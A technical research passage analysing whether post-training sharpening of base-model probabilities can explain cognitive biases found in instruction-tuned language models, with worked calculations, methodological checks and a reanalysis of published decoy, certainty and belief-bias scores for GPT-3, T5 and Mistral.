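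*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes a related problem in ordinary multiple-choice tests, without any sharpening. One question asks what a person who wants to submerge himself in water should use, and the options are a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. A language model gives much of its probability to "bathtub", which is not an option. That leaves little for the correct answer, "whirlpool bath", and "puddle" can score higher. The competition is between surface forms, which are particular wordings of an idea.

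Holtzman and colleagues' correction divides each option's probability after the question by its probability after a neutral phrase such as "the answer is:". An option then scores well if the question makes it much more likely than usual, even if its wording is rare. They tested the correction on eight sizes of GPT-2 and GPT-3, and it gave the best or joint best accuracy on 62% to 87% of their datasets, depending on the model.

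To show that competition was the cause, they reversed the questions in COPA, a test of cause and effect. The original questions compare how likely each reason is after "The bar closed because", while the reversed ones compare how likely "the bar closed" is after each reason. The reversed questions score the same string each time, so wordings cannot compete. Changing "it was 3 AM" to "it was 3:30AM" lowered the log-probability from about −16 to −20 in the original direction but left it at about −12 in the reversed one. This example demonstrates the mechanism, but the experiment is weaker evidence for the paper's conclusion that competition explains most of the correction's advantage. Plain probability scoring improved on the reversed questions in only four of the eight models and got worse in three.

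Later researchers were more cautious about the correction. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) showed in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* that competition cannot have changed the answer if the total probability outside the listed options is smaller than the top option's lead over the next one. In their example, "whirlpool bath" has 55%, "puddle" has 35%, and 10% goes elsewhere. Even if all of that 10% belonged to other words for a puddle, "puddle" would reach only 45%.

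The same test rules out a reversal by sharpening. When α is above 1, splitting a probability into parts lowers its total sharpened weight, so the wordings for a puddle would together weigh at most 0.45^α, which is less than 0.55^α. In general, if one wording of an answer is more likely than all the wordings of a rival answer combined, sharpening cannot put the rival ahead.

Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, trained an English model and a Spanish model on the same documents, in the original and in translation. On a set of school science questions, the English model scored 5.3 points higher when answers were scored by plain probability. A correction like the one Holtzman and colleagues proposed reduced the gap only to 4.4 points, and dividing by the number of tokens widened it to 8.0. The gap disappeared when the models wrote out their own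 answers. Janeiro and colleagues recommend writing up to six versions of every option and scoring each option by its most likely version. That suits a test of knowledge, which checks whether the model knows a fact in any form. A bias study needs the total probability of each answer, so it should add up the probabilities of all the versions.

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) estimated such totals without listing wordings in advance. They drew 50 answers to each question and, for most kinds of answer, had a second language model reduce them to a short standard form, so that "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" both counted as Paris. Grouping gives the right totals for each model, but it does not make the tuned total a power of the base total. To predict the effect of sharpening, researchers have to raise each wording's probability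 to the power α before adding. It is simpler to ask for a single letter as the answer.

### Answers reached by reasoning

A model that reasons before it answers can reach the same answer through many chains of reasoning, and each chain is a separate string, so the arithmetic is the same as for wordings. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) starts with the case where the right answer is more probable than any single wrong answer but less probable than all the wrong answers combined. Sharpening then raises accuracy, and training a model towards its own sharpened distribution improved single-attempt scores on MATH500 by up to 23 points. When a model chooses between two phones, the same process could change which phone it prefers, even if training never rewarded that change.

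Nakkiran and colleagues found that when base models reasoned through school mathematics problems, their most common answer was nearly always right, but it often made up well below 100% of their answers. In such cases, sharpening could change how the answers rank. *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points* (2026) cites a result by Yang, Sun and Ma in which sharpening raised the total probability of correct chains but made majority votes less accurate.

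Sharpening whole answers can also give a different result from sharpening one token at a time, as a low temperature does. If the ten wordings from the earlier example all begin with the same token, a temperature of 0.5 raises the target's share from 60% to 69%, while squaring the probabilities of whole answers lowers it to 18%. *Scalable Power Sampling* (Ji, Tutunov et al., 2026) showed that the two methods differ by a scaling factor for each token, which depends on how the probability is spread over the continuations. Here the target's ten continuations each have a probability of 0.1, so the factor is 10 × 0.1² = 0.1 for the target's first token and 1 for the competitor's. Multiplying 0.60² by 0.1 gives the 0.036 found before.

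A reversal in answers that follow long reasoning is therefore poor evidence of an added preference. To test for one, researchers should have both models answer immediately.

### Unequal sharpening

So far α has been the same in both versions of a question. Suppose instead that tuning sharpens the control version with α = 3 and the treatment version with α = 1.5. If the base log-odds are 0.4 and 0.6, the tuned log-odds are 1.2 and 0.9. The bias changes from +0.05 to −0.06, even though tuning only sharpened each version.

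This can happen only if the base model favors the same answer in both versions and the exponents differ by a larger factor than the log-odds do. Here those factors are 2 and 1.5. If the cue moves the base model's probability across 50%, the two tuned log-odds keep their opposite signs whatever the exponents are, so the bias keeps its direction. If the base model is evenly split on a question, the tuned model is too, at any α. These two kinds of question give the best evidence when researchers suspect unequal sharpening.

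The exponent α may differ between two versions of a question. *Sharpen Without Search* reports that the exponent a model learned in training ranged from 1.19 to 2.02, depending on one training setting, and that it rose mostly on the model's own answers. The range compares different training runs, so it doesn't show that α differs between versions of a question. But the rise mostly on the model's own answers suggests that a single α may not describe all the text a model handles.

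Greater sensitivity to wording is less convincing evidence, because uniform sharpening would also produce it. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared Llama 2 with its chat version and found that paraphrasing a question explained a larger share of the variation in the chat model's answers. Suppose a base model picks an option 55% of the time under one paraphrase and 45% under another. The paraphrase then explains 1% of the variance in its answers. After sharpening at α = 10, the model picks the option 88% and 12% of the time, and the paraphrase explains 58%.

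Researchers can check for unequal sharpening directly by estimating α separately on two sets of neutral questions, one matched to the control version and the other to the treatment version in length, layout and number of options.

### Base models that do not answer the question

The remaining false alarms come from measurement. Itzhak and colleagues' base models kept responding with further questions, so the researchers compared the probabilities of a fixed set of answers instead. This method always produces an answer, even if that answer has nothing to do with the options.

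Suppose a base model answers 20% of the questions based on their content, with a bias of 0.30 on those, and answers the rest based on the position of the options. If the researchers balance the order of the options, the position-based answers contribute no bias, and the measured score is 0.06. A tuned model that answers every question based on its content, with the same bias of 0.30, will score 0.30. The score is five times higher because the tuned model can handle the question format.

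A change in the number of options makes this worse. A model that always chooses the last option picks the target half the time when there are two options in balanced order and a third of the time when there are three, so its decoy score is −0.17. If tuning teaches it to read the options and leaves it with no bias, the score rises by 0.17. Itzhak and colleagues found a base model that nearly always chose the last option.

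The total probability on the listed options is a useful but insufficient first check. Wiegreffe and colleagues got it close to 100% in all six of their models by listing lettered options and adding one example. In two of the three base models, accuracy was highest when the total was lowest, so a model can print a valid letter without making better use of the question. A stricter check is to include some questions with an obvious answer, such as a choice between two phones where one is both cheaper and better. If the base model does not choose the obvious answer far more often than chance, its bias score is close to meaningless.

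Examples in the prompt can help if they teach the format without favouring the target. Itzhak and colleagues used unrelated choices, such as a white shirt or a black one. With these examples, one base model's certainty score rose from 0.03 to 0.31, so a low score without examples is weak evidence that a base model lacks a bias.

### Different scoring rules

A bias can also appear to reverse because a study scores the two models differently. In the two-question example, the base model's average score is −0.07 if researchers use its probabilities. If they use its top choices, question 1 scores 1, question 2 scores 0, and the average is +0.50. Scoring a base model by probability and its tuned version by top choice could therefore show a large reversal even if tuning didn't change the model.

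The correction by Holtzman and colleagues changes a model's log-odds on the question from ℓ to ℓ − b, where b is the log-odds between the two options after the neutral phrase. The gap between control and treatment stays the same, but the point at which the model switches from one option to the other moves. With base log-odds of 0.2 in the control and 0.8 in the treatment, the target is the top choice in both versions, and the score from top choices is 0. If b is 0.5, the corrected log-odds are −0.3 and 0.3, so the target is the top choice only in the treatment, and the score is 1.

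If researchers correct both models, and tuning sharpened the answers to the neutral phrase by the same α, the corrected tuned value is αℓ − αb = α(ℓ − b), and the limits on sharpening still hold. If they correct only the base model, they compare ℓ − b with αℓ, which can even have the opposite sign. Itzhak and colleagues corrected only the base models, though they report that small trials with corrected tuned models gave similar results.

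Scoring both models under the same rule could put one of them at a disadvantage. Wiegreffe and colleagues concluded that base models do best without a list of options and with the correction, while tuned models do best with lettered options and no correction. Their study had no matched pairs of base and tuned models, so this may not hold for every pair. Janeiro and colleagues cite a comparison in which three common scoring rules disagreed by more than ten points of accuracy on one benchmark. Researchers should score both models under both rules and should not count a signature that appears only when the two models are scored under different rules.

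The prompt is also part of the scoring rule. Tuned models often receive a chat format and an opening instruction to answer briefly. If the base model gets neither, that difference alone could make the two models' measured biases differ.

### Too few questions

A study can miss a real bias in the base model. Suppose a base model picks the target 50% of the time in the control version and 55% in the treatment version, and a study asks 200 independent questions in each. The difference between the two rates has a standard error of about 0.05, so the study will find a statistically significant bias only about one time in six. Sharpening with α = 3.4 raises the true bias to 0.16, which the same study will detect about nine times in ten. The study will most likely report that the base model had no bias and the tuned model has one.

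For shares near 50%, the number of questions needed in each version to detect a bias of size d four times in five, at the usual 5% significance level, is roughly

n ≈ 3.9 / d²

This gives about 390 questions for a bias of 0.10, 1,570 for 0.05 and 39,000 for 0.01. Questions made from templates each provide less information, because a model tends to answer questions from the same template alike. If 300 questions come from three templates and the correlation between answers within a template is 0.05, the share in each version is about as uncertain as with 50 independent questions.

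Itzhak and colleagues tested whether the two scores differ significantly, which is better than testing each against zero but only establishes that the bias changed. To rule out sharpening, researchers should calculate the required α from the largest base bias in the confidence interval, not from the measured one. Reading the probabilities directly removes the randomness of sampling answers, but the choice of questions and templates can still affect the result.

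### The wrong starting model

All the formulas compare a tuned model with the model it started from. Suppose a developer starts from a model with log-odds of 0.1 and 0.3, and tuning sharpens it with α = 3. The bias grows from +0.05 to +0.14. If researchers do not have that starting model and instead compare the tuned model with an earlier one from the same company, with log-odds of 0.3 and 0.1, the bias will appear to go from −0.05 to +0.14, and they will report a reversal.

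A shared name or size is not enough to establish that one model came from another. This is a particular problem with commercial models. Itzhak and colleagues acknowledge that two of the GPT-3 models they compared may differ by more than instruction tuning, since the details are not public.

Even within the right model family, the correct starting model depends on the training stage being studied. For preference optimization, it is usually the instruction-tuned model, which then replaces the base model in the formulas. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three models, each trained from the one before: the base model Mistral-7B-v0.1, an instruction-tuned version, and a preference-optimized version. The last model's confidence was much less accurate than that of the other two. Comparing only the first and last models could not have shown at which stage the change happened. Bias studies can use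 the same three-model design.

### Checklist for a reported signature

1. Does the pattern appear on individual questions, or only in the average?
2. Does it remain when the comparison is between the target and its original competitor, with all other responses set aside?
3. Did the models answer with a single letter? If not, does the cue change how many ways there are to give an answer?
4. Does it appear on questions where the base model splits evenly or the cue moves it across 50%? Unequal sharpening cannot explain it there.
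5. Does the base model choose the better option when there obviously is one?
6. Did both models get the same prompt and the same scoring rule?
7. What is the largest base bias that the data allow, and how large an α would turn it into the tuned score?
8. Did the developer tune this exact model, and at which stage?

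## Measuring how far a model was sharpened

If tuning only sharpened a model, the same α should account for its answers to questions with and without the cue. Researchers can estimate α on questions without the cue, use it to predict the tuned model's answers to questions with the cue, and compare the predictions with the model's actual answers. This procedure is original, and numbers in the worked examples are invented unless a source is named.

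### Predicting the treatment versions

1. Measure the log-odds of the target in the starting model and in the tuned model, for the control and treatment versions of every question. Use one-letter answers and the same prompt for both models, and average over both orders of the options.
2. Using only the control versions, fit a straight line: tuned log-odds = c + α × base log-odds.
3. Put the base log-odds of the treatment versions into the same line to get a prediction for each.
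4. Subtract the predictions from the tuned log-odds and average the differences.

The slope of the line is the sharpening exponent. The intercept c is a preference added by tuning that appears with or without the cue, such as a preference for expensive phones. The average difference in step 4 is the cue-dependent shift, the part of the reward tilt that appears only when the cue is present. Under pure sharpening, c and the shift should both be zero.

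| Version | Base log-odds | Prediction from α = 2 | Tuned log-odds | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | −1 | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| Control | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Control | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Treatment | −0.5 | −1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Treatment | 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Treatment | 1.5 | 3 | 4.5 | 1.5 |

The control versions lie exactly on a line with slope 2 and intercept 0. All three treatment versions lie 1.5 above it, so tuning doubled the base log-odds and added a preference of 1.5 that depends on the cue.

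In percentages, the bias score is 0.11 in the base model and 0.35 in the tuned model. Sharpening with α = 2 would have raised it only to 0.15, so it accounts for about a fifth of the increase. The first treatment question alone rules out pure sharpening, because its log-odds went from −0.5 to 0.5, which changed the top choice.

The fit should exclude the treatment versions, because including them would attribute part of the cue's effect to sharpening. A single line through all six points has a slope of 2.26 and reduces the average difference on the treatment versions from 1.5 to about 0.7.

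The control versions should also cover the range of base log-odds found in the treatment versions. Otherwise, the prediction requires extending the line beyond the data. Neutral questions on other subjects can fill gaps in that range, but they need their own intercept because they have no target.

Real points will scatter around the line, so the shift needs a confidence interval. To get one, researchers can draw question pairs at random with replacement, refit the line, recompute the shift, and repeat this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the recomputed shifts is the interval. If several questions share a template, researchers should draw whole templates instead. Refitting the line each time accounts for the uncertainty in α, which is itself an estimate. In *Less Loss, Fixed Weights*, Yang (2026) resampled test documents 2,000 times but kept the fitted corrections fixed, and acknowledged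 that the intervals leave out the uncertainty in the fit.

If the interval excludes zero, one straight line can't describe both versions. Unequal sharpening could move the treatment versions off the line, so researchers should fit a separate slope to them before calling the shift an added preference.

### Noise in the base log-odds

Errors in the base log-odds spread the points sideways without moving them up or down, which makes the fitted line too flat. On average,

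fitted slope = α × V / (V + E)

where V is the variance of the true base log-odds across questions and E is the variance of the measurement error.

In the example, the control log-odds of −1, 0 and 1 have a variance of 0.67. If researchers estimate each of them from about a dozen sampled answers, E is roughly 0.33, and a true α of 2 gives a fitted slope of about 1.33. This flatter slope can create a false signature. Suppose tuning only sharpened the model and moved the treatment versions to −1, 1 and 3, which average 1. The fitted line predicts an average of 0.67, so the researchers report an added preference of 0.33 that doesn't exist.

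Reading the probabilities directly removes the sampling error, but a base model's log-odds also move with the wording and the order of the options. A second measurement of the base model, with different paraphrases, corrects for this. The slope is then

covariance(tuned, second measurement) / covariance(first measurement, second measurement)

If the errors in the two measurements are unrelated to each other and to the tuned model's errors, they add nothing to either covariance on average.

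Another check is to run the regression backwards, predicting base log-odds from tuned log-odds, and estimate α as 1 divided by the slope. Errors in the tuned log-odds make this estimate too high. If the errors in the two models are unrelated, the true α lies between the forward and backward estimates.

Fitting a temperature is a backward method. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) fits the temperature at which a tuned model's option probabilities best match those of its base model. After pure sharpening, that temperature would equal α. The paper found that questions on which the two models had different top choices pushed the temperature far too high. If the base model gives one of two options 40% and the tuned model prefers that option, no temperature can bring its tuned probability below 50%, so the best fit is an infinite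 temperature.

Luo and colleagues therefore fitted the temperature only on questions where the base and tuned models had the same top choice. This suited their goal of correcting overconfidence without needing the right answers. It would be a mistake in a test of sharpening, because it drops the questions where the top choice changed, and such a change on a one-letter question is evidence against sharpening.

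### Why lower entropy does not identify sharpening

An added preference can lower entropy as much as sharpening does. For example, if two neutral questions have base log-odds of −1 and 1, sharpening with α = 2.75 moves the log-odds to −2.75 and 2.75. An added preference that raises both by 3 moves them to 2 and 4. In both cases, the average entropy falls from 0.58 to 0.23.

The regression gives a slope of 2.75 for the sharpened model and 1 for the tilted one. Converting the drop in entropy into an α would give 2.75 for both, and would therefore overpredict how much sharpening had amplified any bias in the tilted model. The earlier comparison with entropy loss is thus only a rough screen, and the regression should replace it where the log-odds are available.

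### Temperatures that undo tuning

Most published evidence on the size of α comes from research on calibration. A model is calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the answers to which it assigns a probability of 70% are correct. Base models are often nearly calibrated on multiple-choice questions, while tuned models tend to be overconfident. Xie et al. and Luo et al. both cite OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 technical report for this contrast.

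The usual correction for miscalibration divides the tuned model's log-odds by a temperature T. If tuning only sharpened a calibrated base model, the T that restores calibration equals the sharpening exponent α. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) writes the correction as raising each probability to a power, which is the sharpening formula with an exponent that can be below 1.

Early evidence favoured a single temperature. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) examined a model trained by RLHF to be helpful and harmless. The model looked badly miscalibrated, but setting the temperature to T = 2.5 largely fixed this on three evaluations. An α of about 2.5 would produce this result. This evidence is indirect because calibration compares a model's confidence with its accuracy, not with the base model's answers. A tuned model could reverse the base model's preference on many questions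 and still be calibrated at T = 2.5. The paper called this a quick experiment and warned that more intensive training might distort calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature could not fix.

Later results were mixed. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, GPT-4's token probabilities remained worse calibrated than the probabilities it stated in words, even after temperature scaling. When *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) fitted temperatures to known answer distributions, the average gap between probability and frequency fell from 0.28 to 0.07 for GPT-4 and from 0.20 to 0.06 for GPT-3.5, but only from 0.13 to 0.11 for Llama-3-70B.

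In *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a small added network chose a temperature for each token. On MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects, the calibration error of Llama-2-7b-Chat was 0.298 with no correction, 0.270 with one temperature and 0.125 with adaptive temperatures. Some of that improvement came from the choice of training loss, since the other two losses Xie and colleagues tried gave errors of 0.149 or higher. For Llama-2-13b-Chat on trivia questions, one temperature did nearly as well as the adaptive method, cutting the error from 0.150 to 0.065, compared with 0.061.

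Newer work on calibration hasn't settled whether α is uniform. Luo and colleagues reduced the calibration error of Gemma-3-12B-Instruct on MMLU from 23.7% to 8.6%, but they fitted a separate temperature for each of the 57 subjects. The analysis in *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) assumes that tuning changes the scale by different amounts on different questions, but does not measure this.

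Yang made one of the few comparisons across training stages. Tuned models predict ordinary web text less well than their base models do, and Yang tested how much of this decline a fixed correction could undo. The correction combined a temperature with a constant bonus or penalty for each of about 4,000 common tokens. OLMo-2 is useful here because its developers released the model after each stage. In the table, DPO stands for direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model.

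| Model | Stage | Fitted temperature | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | Instruction tuning | 1.09 | 9% |
| | DPO | 1.20 | 23% |
| | Final | 1.20 | 23% |
| OLMo-2 7B | Instruction tuning | 1.13 | 18% |
| | DPO | 1.26 | 34% |
| | Final | 1.28 | 36% |

The base models had temperatures very close to 1, so most of the apparent sharpening in the 1B model, and about half in the 7B model, came after instruction tuning. The small instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 and SmolLM2 had temperatures of only 1.02 and 1.05.

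If an α of 1.28 also held for bias questions, sharpening could explain only small changes in bias. For example, with base log-odds of 0.2 and 0.8, it would raise the bias score from 0.14 to 0.17. But web text differs greatly from the chat format in which developers tune these models, and α may be considerably larger in that format.

A fitted temperature above 1 is also weak evidence of sharpening. When Yang doubled a simulated model's log-probabilities, the method found a temperature of 1.99, close to the correct 2. But when Yang damaged the simulated model with random noise, without changing its temperature, the same kind of correction still recovered 29% of the loss. In the real models, even the best correction left almost two thirds of the loss unexplained.

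Researchers who use the three-model design described earlier can fit α and the cue-dependent shift after each stage. If preference optimization only amplified a bias, α would rise and the shift would stay the same. A jump in the shift would point to the stage that added the preference.

### How often the top token changes

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) also compared base and tuned models token by token. Llama-2-7b-chat answered 1,000 prompts, always choosing its most likely token. At each position, the base model ranked the possible next tokens given the same preceding text. The chat model's token was the base model's top choice at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. Most of the tokens outside the top three were stylistic, such as "However" and "Thank".

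High agreement sounds like support for sharpening, but token-by-token sharpening requires 100% agreement. The top token changed at 22.3% of positions, and these changes need another explanation. (Sharpening whole answers can change some of them, because it takes the rest of the answer into account.)

The agreement rate also overstates how alike the models are when each generates its own text, because the base model received the tuned model's text as a prefix and the two distributions grew more similar as the answer went on. A bias question that asks for one letter tests the first position, where the models tend to differ most, so an average over long answers reveals little about a bias that depends on a single token.

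Recent studies of reinforcement learning on mathematics found smaller but still important changes. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba compared Qwen2.5-32B with two versions of it, one trained with the DAPO recipe and one with SimpleRL. The distributions were almost identical at more than 83% of positions for DAPO and 98% for SimpleRL. At most of these positions the model was already confident, so sharpening would barely have changed them. But at some of them the model was uncertain, which is hard to explain if the same α applied everywhere.

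At the positions that did change noticeably, the tuned model's top token matched the base model's only about 30% of the time. It was in the base model's top three over 80% of the time for DAPO and 90% for SimpleRL. So training mostly promoted plausible alternatives, which is closer to a reward tilt than to sharpening. Supervised fine-tuning changed many more positions. The team also found that DAPO could raise or lower entropy, depending on how much a single training step was allowed to increase a token's probability.

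In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether such rare changes matter. They compared Qwen3-4B-Base with a version trained by reinforcement learning. The two models' top tokens differed at about 4% of positions. On 120 competition problems, the base model was right 10.0% of the time and the trained model 19.3%. When the base model wrote the answers but used the trained model's top token wherever the two differed, it was right 18.4% of the time.

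They also separated the effect of choosing different tokens from the effect of choosing the same tokens more decisively. Every answer in the mixed condition began with "Alright", and forcing the base model to begin with that word raised its accuracy to 13.2%. Using the base model's own top token wherever the two models later disagreed, which is extreme sharpening at those positions, brought it to 14.7%. Most of the remaining gain therefore depended on tokens that the base model did not prefer. Bias questions may behave differently, but the result shows that even when two models agree on 96% of their tokens, most of their difference in behaviour can come from changes that sharpening cannot make.

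### Building a sharpened control

A more direct test is to build a control model that differs from the base model only by sharpening and give it the same bias questions as the tuned model.

For one-letter answers, researchers can sharpen the base model's output without any training. They apply the α fitted on neutral questions to the base model's probabilities for the options, then score the result exactly as they score the tuned model. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) made a similar comparison for another purpose, sampling models at seven temperatures from 0.5 to 5. Changing the temperature did not match fine-tuning, even when the researchers picked the best temperature for each prompt after seeing the results.

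Longer answers are harder, because a low sampling temperature sharpens each token separately. As in the earlier example with ten wordings, this can have the opposite effect from sharpening whole answers. Suppose a user states a wrong opinion. The base model begins with "Yes" 40% of the time and always continues the same way, and it begins with "No" 60% of the time and continues with one of three equally likely corrections. With α = 2, low-temperature sampling reduces "Yes" to 31%, because the weights are 0.40² and 0.60². Sharpening whole answers raises it to 57%, because the weights are 0.40² and 3 × 0.20². The choice of control therefore determines whether sharpening appears to make the model more or less sycophantic.

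Karan and Du's power sampling draws whole answers from approximately p_base^α. The model writes a block of text, up to 192 tokens long in their experiments. The algorithm then picks a random earlier point and has the model rewrite everything after it. The chance of keeping the new version depends on the ratio of its probability to the old version's, raised to the power α and corrected for how likely the model is to propose each version. After ten such attempts, the model writes the next block.

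Power sampling with α = 4 raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500 from 49.6% to 74.8%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 78.5%. Low-temperature sampling alone reached 69.0%, so most of the gain from power sampling did not require sharpening whole answers. Karan and Du estimate that power sampling generates almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

Power sampling can also fall short of its target distribution. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, point out that p_base^α differs from the base distribution mainly at a few uncertain positions, but the algorithm picks its rewriting points uniformly, so it wastes much of its computation elsewhere. On hard competition problems, Zhang, Lu and colleagues found that power sampling raised the share of responses with no final answer from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share ending in repetition from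 6.7% to 13.1%. If a power-sampled control shows less bias than the tuned model, poor sampling could be the reason. Bias researchers can check for this by keeping answers short enough to compare the sampler's output with exact probabilities.

A third way to build a control is to train one. Mittal and colleagues used the same reinforcement learning procedure for sharpening and for task rewards, changing only the objective. In one condition, the reward was the logarithm of the answer's probability under the starting model, with no KL penalty. The best possible model then always gives the single most likely answer, which is the limit of sharpening as α grows. In another condition, there was no reward, only a penalty for differing from p_base^α, so the best possible model is that distribution. They compared these two conditions with rewarding correct answers, and with combining that reward with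 sharpening.

Two models of about 3 billion parameters were trained for 500 steps on mathematics problems, with eight answers to each problem. The results for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct show why a trained control needs care. Minerva is a second mathematics test, and all figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Reward | Answer length in training | MATH500, stopped early | MATH500, last checkpoint | Minerva, last checkpoint |
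|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | Variable | 63.5 | 19.6 | 10.4 |
| Log-probability | Fixed | 63.1 | 60.0 | 24.6 |
| Correct answer | Variable | 66.8 | 66.9 | 27.2 |
| Correct answer | Fixed | 65.8 | 65.8 | 26.7 |

The collapse to 19.6% came from the preference for short answers described earlier. In the fixed-length condition, the model kept writing past its end-of-answer marker during training, so it could not raise its reward by stopping sooner. When Mittal and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model, the sharpening reward kept rising even as accuracy fell, so the problem was the objective itself. Training towards p_base^α was also unstable.

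The last checkpoint of such a run would be a poor control for a bias study, because a model that has learned to stop early may give different answers for that reason alone. It would be better to save several checkpoints, fit α at each on neutral one-letter questions, and use the one whose α is closest to the tuned model's. Choosing a checkpoint by its bias score would make the comparison circular. The run must also start from the same model that the tuned model started from. Mittal and colleagues began with instruction-tuned models, so their runs show what further sharpening does to a tuned model, not what instruction tuning did to a base model.

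They did not measure cognitive biases in their sharpened models, and neither did Karan and Du or Zhang, Lu and colleagues. All of them tested mostly mathematics, though Karan and Du also tested code, science questions and general helpfulness. The closest result is on gender bias. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* mentions that Bai and colleagues found in 2022 that models trained with RLHF had gender-bias scores very similar to those of a base model sampled at a lower temperature. Sharpening could therefore account for the size of those scores. To show that it did, researchers would have to compare the models question by question, because two models can have the same average bias but favour different answers.

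## Decoy, certainty and belief biases in GPT-3, T5 and Mistral

The claim that tuning strengthens cognitive biases comes mainly from *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak et al., 2024), which concluded that tuning either introduces biases or amplifies existing ones. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) cites the study only for the claim that instruction tuning introduces biases that base models lack. The published scores support that claim less often than one might expect. The calculations below, which use those scores, are original to this report.

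### The models and the questions

The study's base models were DaVinci (the original GPT-3), T5 with 11 billion parameters, and Mistral-7B. The tuned models were DaVinci-002, DaVinci-003, Flan-T5 and Mistral-Instruct. Itzhak and colleagues treated DaVinci-002 as instruction-tuned and DaVinci-003 as having had RLHF as well.

These models are old (GPT-3 dates from 2020 and Mistral-7B from 2023), so their scores are a poor guide to how biased current systems are. They are still useful for studying sharpening, because few later studies of these biases tested both a base model and its tuned version.

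| Questions | Control | Treatment | Templates | Prices or prizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frying pans | 96 | 1,152 | 4 | $9.99 to $179.99 |
| Phones | 120 | 1,440 | 4 | $100 to $900 |
| Cars | 120 | 1,440 | 4 | $5,000 to $35,000 |
| Real estate | 96 | 1,152 | 4 | $80,000 to $500,000 |
| Certainty effect | 336 | 504 | 3 | $2,400 to $5,000 |
| Belief bias | 672 | 672 | 7 | – |

The first four rows are the decoy questions. A decoy differed from the target by 25% or 50% in price, by 10 to 20 points in quality, or both. The lottery questions gave the chances as probabilities in some versions and as percentages in others. The researchers used every order of the options for both biases. The belief questions use arguments from *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022), with extra templates.

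These counts overstate the independent evidence. If each pair of products appears in four templates and two orders, the 432 control questions about products come from only 54 pairs.

### Choosing an answer for each model

The tuned models generated their answers by always taking the most likely next token, and usually produced a short phrase such as "Brand 2". On the certainty questions, fewer than 5% of Flan-T5's answers were unclear, and the researchers dropped them.

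For the base models, the researchers compared the probabilities of a fixed list of answers, using the correction described earlier to allow for a model that favours "Option 2" after the word "Answer:" whatever the question was. They divided each answer's probability after the question by its probability after "Answer:" alone, and took the answer with the highest ratio as the model's choice. The logarithm of this ratio is called domain conditional pointwise mutual information (DC-PMI). Pointwise mutual information measures how much more likely one text becomes in the presence of another, and "domain conditional" refers to the short neutral phrase in the denominator. Holtzman and colleagues included this phrase because GPT-2 and GPT-3 give very erratic probabilities for an answer with no context.

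The correction can change which answer the study records. Suppose a base model gives "Brand 1" a probability of 0.5 and "Brand 2" a probability of 0.3 after a question about phones, but 0.010 and 0.004 after "Answer:" alone. Dividing the first probability by the second gives 50 for Brand 1 and 75 for Brand 2, so the study would record Brand 2.

### The published scores

A dagger marks a tuned score that did not differ significantly from the base model's score.

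| Model | Decoy Expensive | Decoy Cheaper | Certainty | Belief Valid | Belief Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DaVinci (base) | −0.15 | −0.17 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| DaVinci-002 | −0.13† | −0.08 | 0.24 | 0.19† | 0.55 |
| DaVinci-003 | −0.02 | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.65 |
| T5 (base) | 0.02 | −0.15 | 0.09 | −0.03 | 0.03 |
| Flan-T5 | −0.18 | 0.20 | 0.17† | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Mistral (base) | 0.03 | −0.05 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
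| Mistral-Instruct | 0.24 | −0.03† | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.31 |

Of the 20 differences between base and tuned models, 16 were significant, and 15 of those were increases. Some of the increases, such as DaVinci-002's on Decoy Cheaper, only brought a negative score closer to zero, which is hardly a stronger bias. Itzhak and colleagues list Flan-T5's certainty score of 0.17 as an example of higher bias after tuning, although it did not differ significantly from T5's 0.09.

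They also tested GPT-4, giving it one example of the answer format because it sometimes declined to choose. It scored 0.38 on Decoy Expensive, 0.05 on Decoy Cheaper, 0.20 on certainty, 0.15 on Belief Valid and 0.41 on Belief Invalid. OpenAI has not released GPT-4's base model, so these scores cannot show what tuning did.

### What sharpening predicts for these scores

Every score in the table counts one answer per question, and sharpening never changes the top choice, so sharpening over the listed options would leave every bias score in the table unchanged. In a clean comparison, each of the 16 significant differences would rule out pure sharpening.

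One problem with this comparison is the scoring rule. In the phone example, the study records Brand 2 as the base model's answer, but without the correction the model's top choice is Brand 1. A copy of this model changed only by sharpening would write "Brand 1", and the study would count that as a change.

If tuning had only sharpened the models, after the neutral phrase as well as after the question, the tuned models' corrected certainty scores would have stayed at 0.00 for DaVinci and 0.03 for Mistral. In the small trials mentioned earlier, they instead resembled the uncorrected tuned scores, which were far higher. The correction is therefore unlikely to explain the largest changes, though the paper gives no figures for these trials.

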